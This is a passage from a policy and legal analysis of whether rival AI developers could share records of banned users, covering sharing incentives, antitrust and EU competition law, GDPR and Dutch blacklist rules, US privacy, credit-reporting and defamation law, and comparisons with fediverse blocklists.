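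Detectors also have a base-rate problem, which may be worse because they check conversations, and an active customer can have hundreds in a month. Sharing a detector doesn't guarantee privacy either. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, so A would have to check that nobody could extract its customers' messages from the detector. A would also have to trust B to keep the detector secure, since a scammer with a copy could rewrite her messages until the detector stopped flagging them.

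## Would rival developers share, and does competition law allow it?

When a developer shares a ban record, most of the benefit goes to its rivals. They can refuse a fraudster without having to detect the fraud themselves, while the developer that shared the record takes on some legal risk and may reveal how it caught the fraudster. It therefore has little commercial reason to share its records unless it must do so to see everyone else's.

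### What a developer gains by contributing

Suppose a group of developers exchanges records once a month. Each month, contributing costs a developer c, and access to the others' records is worth v. A developer that stops contributing still sees that month's records but loses access from the next month on. A dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, where δ is slightly below 1, partly because the scheme might collapse.

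A developer that always contributes gets v − c every month, which is worth

(v − c) + δ(v − c) + δ²(v − c) + … = (v − c) / (1 − δ).

A developer that stops now gets v this month and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good if

(v − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ v.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives v − c ≥ v − δv, and therefore

c ≤ δv.

If δ is 0.95 and access is worth $100,000 a month, a developer should contribute as long as this costs no more than $95,000.

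That assumes the others notice immediately when a member stops. If they take k months, the member saves c for k months before it loses anything, and the highest c it should accept falls to δᵏv. If noticing takes a year, that is about 54% of v. It could easily take that long, because a developer that holds back its best records looks much like one with well-behaved customers.

The largest developer may gain least, because it already has more of the records. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Suppose three developers with those shares each ban 100 users a month for each percentage point of their share. Suppose also that each record costs $12 to contribute and is worth $10 to each developer that receives it. These amounts are invented, and δ is again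 0.95.

| Share | Records given | Cost (c) | Records received | δv | Worth contributing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,000 | $48,000 | 4,800 | $45,600 | No |
| 27% | 2,700 | $32,400 | 6,100 | $57,950 | Yes |
| 21% | 2,100 | $25,200 | 6,700 | $63,650 | Yes |

If the largest developer leaves, the second receives only the third's 2,100 records. The second's δv falls to $19,950, so it leaves too, and the third has nobody to share with.

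In the table, each record is equally useful to every developer, but banned users may be more likely to move to a bigger one. If users banned by one developer choose between the other two in proportion to market share, about 3,000 go to the largest developer, 3,100 to the second and 2,700 to the third. The largest then no longer receives the fewest useful records, but it still receives the fewest per record it contributes.

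Small changes in cost can decide whether the scheme survives. At $11 a record, the largest developer's cost falls to $44,000 and the developer stays in. The other developers could also pay it to stay, or a government could require every developer to contribute.

The model includes the harm a banned user might do to other people only if that harm also hurts a developer. A romance scam has little effect on v, but a mass shooting can have a large one, as OpenAI found when the families in Tumbler Ridge sued it.

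Fediverse blocklists don't depend on a bargain like this. Anyone can download Seirdy's lists without contributing, and each extra download makes almost no extra work for Seirdy. Volunteer instances don't sell access, so they lose no revenue when they block a server and no market share when another instance becomes safer. List operators do face other burdens, as the harassment of Ro showed.

### Outsiders and models that anyone can run

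A scammer whom every member refuses can still go to a developer outside the scheme, which gets her subscription without incurring c. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to start a register, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that its members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any startups.

If a share q of banned users go to outsiders, members' records are worth less to each other, and contributing pays only when

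c ≤ δ(1 − q)v.

In the $11 example, the largest developer would leave once 4% of banned users went elsewhere, and the scheme would then collapse as before. The more reliably members refuse banned users, the more of those users have a reason to look elsewhere.

Some banned users will download an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run and alter. The developer can't then cut off their access. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to Just Security. A banned hacker who switches therefore loses perhaps half a year of progress. Older models can also write romantic messages, so a romance scammer who switches probably loses nothing they need.

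Running a strong model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill, so a shared record would still inconvenience banned users who want an easy replacement. It would help most against misuse that requires the newest models, and much less against ordinary fraud, which probably accounts for many more bans.

### When the banned customer is a competitor

Many of an AI developer's API customers sell products that compete with its own. Windsurf, for example, made a coding tool that let users choose among many models but used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off API access to some Claude models within five days.

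Ramzanali and Rajan quote two explanations. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, to promote. Some of Windsurf's users left. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another AI company, then bought Windsurf.

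Neither explanation involved misuse, and Windsurf could still offer other companies' models. If Anthropic had also listed Windsurf on a shared register for "breach of terms", and other developers had acted on the listing, Windsurf might have lost those models too. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted this, but a register that accepts vague reasons would let a developer do it.

Accusations of distillation are especially risky because they are usually made against a company building a competing model. Every member of the register could benefit from shutting that company out, so none has much incentive to question the entry. Developers already share indicators of distillation, and sharing only those would be safer than adding the accused companies to a ban record.

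Ramzanali and Rajan want a neutrality rule for developers that sell API access. It would bar them from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. Developers could still refuse customers for unlawful activity or for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Congress could pass such a rule, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could try to issue one, courts could impose it as a remedy in antitrust cases, or developers could adopt it voluntarily.

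The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* acknowledges that some people might see Anthropic's reluctance to help OpenAI as normal competition, but it is more concerned about the conflict of interest with Claude Code. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) would also stop developers from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. It notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act already bans some discrimination by large platforms, but that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

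A neutrality rule would probably allow an accurate ban register, because its exceptions cover refusing known fraudsters. But the exceptions would also give a developer a reason to call a competitor a security risk, and an entry from another company would make that label look better supported than it was. Somebody would need to check the evidence when a refused customer competes with the developer that listed it.

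### Refusing customers together

Anthropic acted alone when it cut off Windsurf, and US law generally lets a company choose its customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, applies to agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

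An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a group boycott. Defederation would resemble one if instances were businesses that agreed on whom to block. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing manufacturers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They sent each other cards identifying the shops that didn't cooperate, and had tribunals to decide whether a garment was a copy. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said the boycott would not have been justified even if the copying were unlawful. Developers that jointly refused everyone accused of distillation would be doing something similar.

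The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se, and that the per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. Pacific could buy stationery elsewhere, but a startup would have trouble replacing Claude, GPT and Gemini at once. A joint ban by their developers is therefore harder to defend, at least when the customer is a business that competes with them. The ruling also suggests that an appeals process wouldn't by itself make such a ban legal.

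A romance scammer doesn't compete with OpenAI, so a court would probably judge a joint ban on her under the rule of reason. The developers' best argument might be that the ban reduced the cost of fraud and made their services more reliable. Arguing that it protected her victims might be less persuasive, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competitive bidding.

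### Exchanging information and deciding alone

Courts have been more lenient when companies shared information without agreeing on what to do about it. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), manufacturers exchanged details of building contracts because some contractors ordered the cement for one job from several of them at a guaranteed price, then took more than the job needed if prices rose. They also told each other which customers were late in paying. The Supreme Court found no violation, noting that there was no evidence the manufacturers had agreed on whom to refuse credit.

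This is the older case most similar to an advisory ban record, although it doesn't protect every exchange of information. The American Action Forum cites the recent settlement between the Department of Justice and Agri Stats, a data company that allegedly helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output by circulating their sensitive information. Ban records should therefore leave out what customers paid and how much they used a model. Rivals might learn something about a developer's business even from its total number of bans.

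Companies now have less official guidance on when competitors may legally work together. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. Their inquiry into possible new guidance dates from February 2026, according to *Comments for the Record for the Joint Public Inquiry* (2026), submitted by the trade association NetChoice.

### The European test for a shared register

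Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition. *Asnef-Equifax* (2006) concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared information about borrowers, including late payments. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if it meets three conditions:

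- the market is not highly concentrated
- lenders can't tell which lender supplied an entry
- all lenders can use the register on non-discriminatory terms

AI developers would have trouble with the first. Squaring the API market shares of the four largest developers, including Meta's 8%, and adding them up gives

40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834

on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A European court might define the market differently, and spending on APIs says little about consumer chatbots, but the developers could hardly count on meeting this condition.

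The second condition conflicts with putting a case number on each record so that another developer can ask for details, though an independent body could pass questions along without revealing who made the entry. The third condition makes the incentive problem harder, since a small developer may have few bans to contribute. Excluding that developer for this reason may put it at a disadvantage against the large members.

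A register that failed a condition could still be exempt if the developers showed that it brought benefits, gave consumers a fair share of them, restricted competition no more than necessary and left enough competition in the market. In *Asnef-Equifax*, the court said that the effect on consumers as a whole mattered, even if some borrowers ended up worse off. That helps developers justify a register that leads them to refuse some customers, though it doesn't help a customer they refuse by mistake.

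### The 2015 Act and its proposed successor for AI

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange certain information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. It followed a 2014 statement in which the Department of Justice and the FTC said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. Companies remained nervous anyway, according to Just Security.

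The Act is still in force, but only temporarily. It expired during the 2025 government shutdown, and Congress renewed it in November until the end of January, when it expired again (PYMNTS, *Key Cybersecurity Measures Again Hang in Balance Amid Partial Government Shutdown*, 2026). After further short extensions, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include provisions on free speech.

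Even a permanent version would cover few ban records. The Act defines a threat indicator in terms of attacks on information systems and weaknesses in their security. A network address used in an attempt to steal API keys could qualify, but a record of someone who used ChatGPT to translate love letters for a scam almost certainly would not. The Act also requires companies to remove personal information they know isn't directly related to a threat, and it does not authorise boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, which arguably include lists of banned customers.

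Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. A Just Security article argues that the Act doesn't cover AI security risks.

They support the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors. The bill, introduced in July, would let companies exchange information about listed AI security risks. These include serious distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with biological or cyber weapons, and certain attacks on critical infrastructure. The list does not include ordinary fraud, harassment or planning a shooting. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk.

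The bill treats shared information and joint restrictions differently. Its provision on exchanging information explicitly does not permit boycotts. Another provision would allow companies to agree to limit the "use" of AI to reduce a listed risk, if they first notified the Department of Justice in writing. Read literally, this might let them jointly ban somebody trying to build a biological weapon. But the sponsors probably had delayed releases in mind, and their summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal.

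### How worried should developers be?

Developers say antitrust law already limits what they discuss. Just Security reports that Meserole told Congress the law had made the Frontier Model Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about stopping it. The exchange Bloomberg Law described was also meant for detection. If companies hesitate to discuss a threat to their own business, they will probably be more cautious about exchanging customers' names.

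Some of this caution may serve the developers' interests. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions for limits on development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

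On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The lawsuit shows that customers may sue even when regulators don't, although it isn't about ban records and its filing doesn't prove that the claims have merit. A ban register would have written rules, so plaintiffs could more easily show that an agreement existed, but they would still have to show that it unlawfully restrained competition.

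In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether developers need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, though the published answers don't include a count. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Coordinating releases is a much more drastic form of cooperation than sharing ban records. If most of these experts thought existing law could handle it, a narrow advisory register probably doesn't need an exemption either.

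Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies how it views a plan before they carry it out. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. A permanent register is less urgent, so its founders could wait. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits, but it would reduce the legal risk included in c.

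### Joint bans or advisory records

Members of a joint ban agree to refuse anyone on the list, while members who share an advisory record agree only to share certain facts and each decide what to do with them. The fediverse mostly works like an advisory record, even though many administrators import lists without checking them.

Advisory records are easier to defend under competition law, and they do less damage when an entry is wrong. Suppose three developers receive a false entry about a customer, and each has a 30% chance of refusing her after looking into it. If their decisions are independent, all three refuse her with probability

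0.3³ = 2.7%.

Under a joint ban, all three refuse her every time. Now suppose the entry is correct and each developer has a 90% chance of refusing a scammer. If they decide independently, all three refuse the scammer about 73% of the time, so at least one accepts her in roughly one case in four. Real decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because all three developers would be reading the same entry. The numbers are invented, but for most kinds of misuse, letting in the extra scammers seems acceptable if it keeps innocent people from losing every service.

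An advisory record can turn into a joint ban if every developer sets its software to automatically refuse any customer who matches it. A court might infer an agreement from that, particularly if the developers had discussed the setting. Each developer should choose its own response to a match and keep a note of why it refused a customer.

The register's members need some way to exclude a developer that takes records without contributing any, or developers will lose their incentive to share. Members don't need to punish a developer that reads an entry and accepts the customer anyway, and a rule that did so would turn the entries from advice into an agreement to boycott.

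## What are the legal risks of passing on a banned user's data?

An advisory record that satisfies competition law can still break other laws, because it shares information about a person who may not have agreed to that. Suppose developer A closes a woman's account and sends developer B her email address, a hash of her phone number and the note "banned for attempted fraud". Nobody has charged her with a crime, and A's reviewers may have misread her conversations.

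If the banned user lives in the EU, A needs a legal justification for sending any of this data, even if all of it is true. If she lives in the United States, A can probably send the email address and the hash, and most of the risk comes from the four words about fraud.

### Legitimate interests in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) covers information about identifiable people. It applies to American developers that offer services in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It doesn't cover information about companies, so an entry about a corporate API customer poses less legal risk.

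Any use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. A fraudster is unlikely to consent to a warning about herself, so A would have to rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted its final guidance on this basis on 10 November 2026. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), a company must check and document three conditions before it uses the data:

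1. The company or a third party has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. No less intrusive method would reasonably serve that interest just as well.
3. The person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Processing personal data counts as a legitimate interest if it is strictly necessary to prevent fraud, according to Recital 47 of the GDPR (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*). Developer A has already removed this user, so the interest in preventing fraud is now mostly developer B's, but the legitimate-interest test also covers a third party's interest.

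Necessity is harder to show. If A could protect B equally well by describing the scammer's pattern of requests, it shouldn't send her email address. A's best answer is that a record might stop her before she starts again, but A would need evidence for this, such as how often banned users return with the same email address.

The balance then depends on how much the record could hurt her and whether she could reasonably expect A to share it. Someone who signs up for a chatbot might expect to lose her account for fraud, but she probably doesn't expect the company's competitors to hear about it. A short expiry date and a human review before sharing would help A's case. The test is settled, but it's unclear how a regulator would apply it to an AI ban register.

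### When a ban counts as criminal data

If a banned user's record concerns a crime, a company needs more than a legitimate interest to share it. Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company handle data about "criminal convictions and offences" only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

Attempted fraud is a crime, but A only suspects it. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator's guidance, ICO's *What is criminal offence data?*, states that unproven allegations count as criminal offence data. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) that information about a prosecution counts even if it didn't end in a conviction. It is less clear whether a company's private suspicion also counts.

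A could try to avoid the question by writing "breach of terms" instead. But B would learn almost nothing from that.

National laws also differ in what data sharing they authorise. British law specifically provides for disclosures through anti-fraud organisations such as Cifas, the UK's shared fraud database. The Dutch government commissioned a study of whether the Netherlands could do the same. Its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek cross-sectorale gegevensdeling tussen private partijen voor fraudebestrijding*, reports the study's conclusion that the Netherlands couldn't copy Cifas directly, mainly because British and Dutch exemptions for criminal data differ. An EU-wide register might therefore need separate permission in several countries.

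### What the Dutch regulator would want to know

The Netherlands has unusually specific guidance on shared blacklists. A Dutch company may keep its own blacklist if it meets the usual conditions for legitimate interests. To share one that contains criminal data, it must apply for a licence with a risk assessment and a written protocol, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Creating a blacklist*. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch supervisory authority rejects license application for blacklist permit* explains that the data protection authority grants a licence only if the sharing is necessary and there are enough safeguards for the people listed.

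The *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026), a recent law, slightly narrowed the definition of criminal data, which no longer includes bans that a court imposes for unlawful or nuisance behaviour. The change took effect on 1 September, according to the *Besluit van 9 juli 2026 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (Staatsblad, 2026). The change doesn't help A, whose record alleges a crime.

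Some industries have obtained licences. DutchNews (2021) reported that more than 160 financial institutions could share details of suspected fraudsters, but only case by case and without a central database. The authority has also approved a protocol that lets ports and airports apply to share the names of people involved in drug crime at their sites, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond akkoord met protocol om criminaliteit te weren uit havens*.

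Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' guidance, *Handreiking cross-sectorale gegevensdeling tussen private partijen*, leaves some room for lists within one sector but rules out cross-sector lists in all but exceptional cases. AI developers probably form one sector. If they opened their list to banks and dating sites, which could also benefit from warnings about romance scammers, they would have very little chance of getting a licence.

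The guidance sets its most detailed requirements for lists that cross sectors. Even in a milder form, several of them would cause trouble for A's record:

- The list should cover specific offences. Car rental firms may warn each other about people who hire cars with false identity documents, but they may not add unrelated kinds of fraud because it seems useful. "Attempted fraud" is probably too broad, and one register for romance scams, distillation and planned shootings almost certainly is.
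- It should cover as small an area as possible. A shopping ban might apply to one shopping centre, but AI developers serve most of the world.
- People should be able to find out beforehand what conduct could put them on the list and which companies would see their entry.
- Entries should expire quickly, and a temporary list is better than a permanent one if the problem is temporary.

The authority refused a licence to a scheme that recorded more than ten kinds of fraud, set no limits on what sort of company could join, and did nothing to protect listed people's access to basic necessities. It also gives the example of a tenant whom a shared list bars from renting social housing anywhere in the province of South Holland for five years. It considers this disproportionate, partly because social tenants can't just move to more expensive homes. A banned AI user has more alternatives, including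 models on her own computer, so a wider ban might be easier to justify. But someone who writes software for a living could lose a lot of income.

### Telling the person and correcting mistakes

Chapter III of the European Union's regulation gives people rights over their data. When A collects a user's data, it has to tell her which companies, or at least what kinds of company, will receive it. Because B gets the data from A rather than from her, it normally has to inform her within a month. B can withhold this notice if telling her would seriously undermine the purpose of using the data, for example during an investigation into a scam network.

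Using that exception for every entry would be hard to defend. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* reports that a Lithuanian court upheld a decision against "shadow blocking", which means restricting users without telling them. The court held that deliberately hiding the restrictions from users violated the GDPR's principle of lawfulness.

If B downloaded A's whole list, it would have to consider notifying people who had never been its customers. With private set intersection, B would learn only about matches and have far fewer people to notify.

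If the entry is false, the user can have A correct it, and she can have it deleted if A has no right to keep it. Article 19 of the GDPR then requires A to tell everyone who received the entry about the correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. European law therefore already requires, to some extent, the retractions that ban records need. The user can also have A restrict its use of a disputed entry while it checks the entry's accuracy. A fraudster can object to an accurate entry too, but A may keep it if A has compelling grounds.

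Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on the score. The same could apply to a register operator that calculated risk scores for developers, even if it never closed an account itself.

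It is less clear that losing access to a chatbot is as significant as being refused a loan. A court might treat a student who uses one for jokes differently from a translator who can't work without it, but B's software wouldn't distinguish between them at sign-up. Having a person review each match avoids much of this problem, if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the record.

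### Whether a hash is still personal data

A might argue that a hashed phone number is not personal data because the hash alone doesn't identify anyone. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent affected shareholders' comments to Deloitte without the shareholders' names. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, the court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

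B has the means to identify the woman A banned if she is also B's customer, because it has its customers' phone numbers and would use the hash to check whether she was one of them. For hashes that matched nobody, B could argue that it couldn't identify the people, but it could still work out their phone numbers by guessing. That argument would be stronger with private set intersection, which makes guessing much harder.

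This would not remove A's own duties. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) notes that a company has to disclose recipients when it collects the data, even if the data might not be personal for those recipients. A also knows who she is throughout, and in this example the email address would probably identify her anyway.

EU regulators are still working out the details. *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) describes an attempt to resolve the uncertainty after the ruling. The draft was open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

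The European Commission has also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Under its wording, as quoted by National Law Review, information would not be personal for a company that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns in a joint opinion, announced in the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026), that this goes further than the court did. B's matches would still be personal data under the Commission's wording, because the purpose of the exchange is to identify customers.

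### What US law treats as content

The main US statute on sharing stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to services that let people send and receive electronic communications, and to services that store or process data for the public. These services may not knowingly disclose the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent. They may give other customer records to anyone except the government, which generally needs a legal order to get them.

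If the Act covers chatbots, A can therefore send B the email address and the hash but usually not the conversation. If it doesn't, the Act doesn't stop A from sending all three, though a promise in A's privacy policy still might.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does cover them and that both prompts and responses are content. She points out that courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Lawfare, a legal publication, also lists AI prompts as an example of content. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots likely meet both of the Act's definitions.

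The US government has acted as though the Act applies. An agent seeking one ChatGPT user's data cited the Act in his application for a warrant to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn treats the citation as a concession by the government, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email searches.

There are also arguments that the Act doesn't bar disclosure. A person who types a prompt is arguably writing to the developer, and the Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta lost the Act's protection for messages they also used for their own business purposes. Many developers use conversations to improve their models, so the same reasoning could place them outside the Act. The California Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, and no court appears to have settled the question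 for chatbots.

Even the words "banned for attempted fraud" might count as content. The Act borrows a definition that includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and A's reason for the ban is a very short summary of what she wrote. A court might instead treat the reason as A's own business record, like a note that she hadn't paid. A detailed summary, such as "asked for messages to persuade widowers to send money", would be much riskier to share.

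Two exceptions fit this case poorly. The first lets a provider disclose content to protect its own rights or property, but A is trying to protect B and the people the user might harm through B's service. The second lets a provider disclose content in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but only to the government. A developer that fears a shooting can tell the police what a user wrote, but would find it much harder to justify telling a rival.

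### When a list operator becomes a credit bureau

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than credit bureaus. Its definition of a "consumer reporting agency" includes anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to third parties, whether for fees or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis", so setting up the register as a non-profit wouldn't avoid it.

Such a report must concern something like a person's character, reputation or creditworthiness, and its expected uses must include deciding whether she is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions, which can include a purchase she starts. An allegation of fraud clearly concerns character. It is not settled whether signing up for a chatbot counts as such a transaction, but an operator would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

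A can avoid the Act by writing directly to B, because the Act excludes reports that cover only the reporter's own dealings with the consumer. That exclusion does not protect an operator that collects A's record and others like it. This is a strong legal reason for developers to exchange records directly, even though an independent operator might be better at protecting the sources of entries from competitors.

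If the operator is an agency, it must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. When someone disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. Many entries could be impossible to verify unless the developer had saved its evidence. The agency must also leave most negative information out of its reports after seven years. A developer that refuses a customer because of a report must tell her, name the agency and explain how to dispute the entry.

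False matches in the register could lead to costly lawsuits. TransUnion, a large US credit bureau, used to check people's first and last names against a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to a man named Sergio Ramirez because of a false match. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people to seek damages because TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to businesses. It rejected the claims of another 6,332 people over the same false alerts because TransUnion hadn't sent theirs to anyone. The register's false matches could affect many more people than TransUnion's did.

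### If the entry is false

The Supreme Court compared the harm in *Ramirez* to defamation, which in US law generally means carelessly or deliberately telling a third party something false that damages someone's reputation. One recipient is enough, so A's message to B counts. Falsely accusing someone of a crime is one of the clearest examples.

A would have a weak defence if it proved only that it had banned her, because a reader would take "banned for attempted fraud" to mean that she had attempted fraud. The statement "Our software flagged this account for possible fraud and nobody has reviewed it" is safer because it is accurate, but it would also give B less reason to act.

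Many US states protect companies from defamation claims when they share warnings in good faith with others who have a legitimate need for them. A company could lose this protection if it knew the warning was false, showed reckless disregard for the truth, or sent it to people with no reason to have it. Courts have long accepted this principle, but whether rival AI developers have enough of a common interest to qualify would depend on the state and the facts.

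The GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act mainly protect individuals, but a company that A wrongly accused of fraud could also sue for defamation. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, because a teenage employee of the agency had confused the contractor with one of the contractor's former employees. The Supreme Court let a jury award of $350,000 stand, most of it punitive damages.

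An operator that counts as a consumer reporting agency gets some protection in return for its duties. The Fair Credit Reporting Act blocks many defamation suits over credit reports unless someone supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. English law is stricter in one respect, because a company that defends a statement as true has to prove it.

### The protection that banks have

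US banks can share suspicions about customers with much less legal risk. Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions tell each other about people and organisations they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. If they follow the rules, they are not liable under federal law, state law or a contract for sharing the information or for failing to tell the customer.

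A bank first has to notify the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and renew the notice every year. Before sharing, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also filed a notice. Both have to keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. These include deciding whether to open or keep an account. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not list that purpose among its nine permitted uses.

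Under FinCEN's 2020 guidance, banks can share information about suspected fraud if they think it may be connected to money laundering, even before they have identified any criminal proceeds. If A and B were banks, they could probably exchange the record from this example. AI developers are not financial institutions under these rules, so they would need Congress to pass a similar law.

A law modeled on section 314(b) would remove most of the American legal risk. It would do little for the woman in the record, because section 314(b) gives people no right to see or dispute what banks tell each other about them. Congress could protect only developers that notify people, correct errors and let records expire, which would give developers a reason to treat people fairly. No American statute could remove A's duties under the GDPR.

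### Why server lists mostly escape these laws

A blocklist entry for a server with thousands of members usually doesn't identify any individual, so the GDPR has little bearing on it. An operator who reads public posts and publishes a domain name isn't disclosing private messages that users entrusted to them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is also unlikely to apply, because the operator isn't reporting on a consumer's eligibility for anything.

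Some servers have only one member. If Jane Smith runs janesmith.example for herself, the domain identifies her, and an entry labelled "harassment" is an accusation against her. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that this exemption does not cover publishing information about people on a website that anyone can read. A volunteer who publishes a blocklist without a company's legal staff could therefore still have some of the same duties as a company.

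Receipts can create legal risks even when the server is large. A screenshot shows who wrote a post and may reveal the author's politics, health or sexuality, which the GDPR gives extra protection. Entries for individual accounts, which FIRES allows, can also identify people. A false accusation against a company or a named administrator could be defamatory whatever the server's size. Many instances publish their blocks without reasons, which frustrates the people they block but reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

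## How have other competing services shared ban records?

Some competing companies share records of people they have banned, despite the legal risks. Uber and Lyft tell each other about dangerous drivers, and British banks report suspected fraudsters to a database that hundreds of other firms can search. Lantern, a scheme run by an alliance of technology companies, helps its members find people who sexually exploit children. All three arrangements concern individuals, so they are closer to an AI ban register than most fediverse blocklists. Matrix, a network of independently run chat servers, is more like the fediverse, but its moderators routinely share bans of individual users.

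### Uber and Lyft's banned drivers

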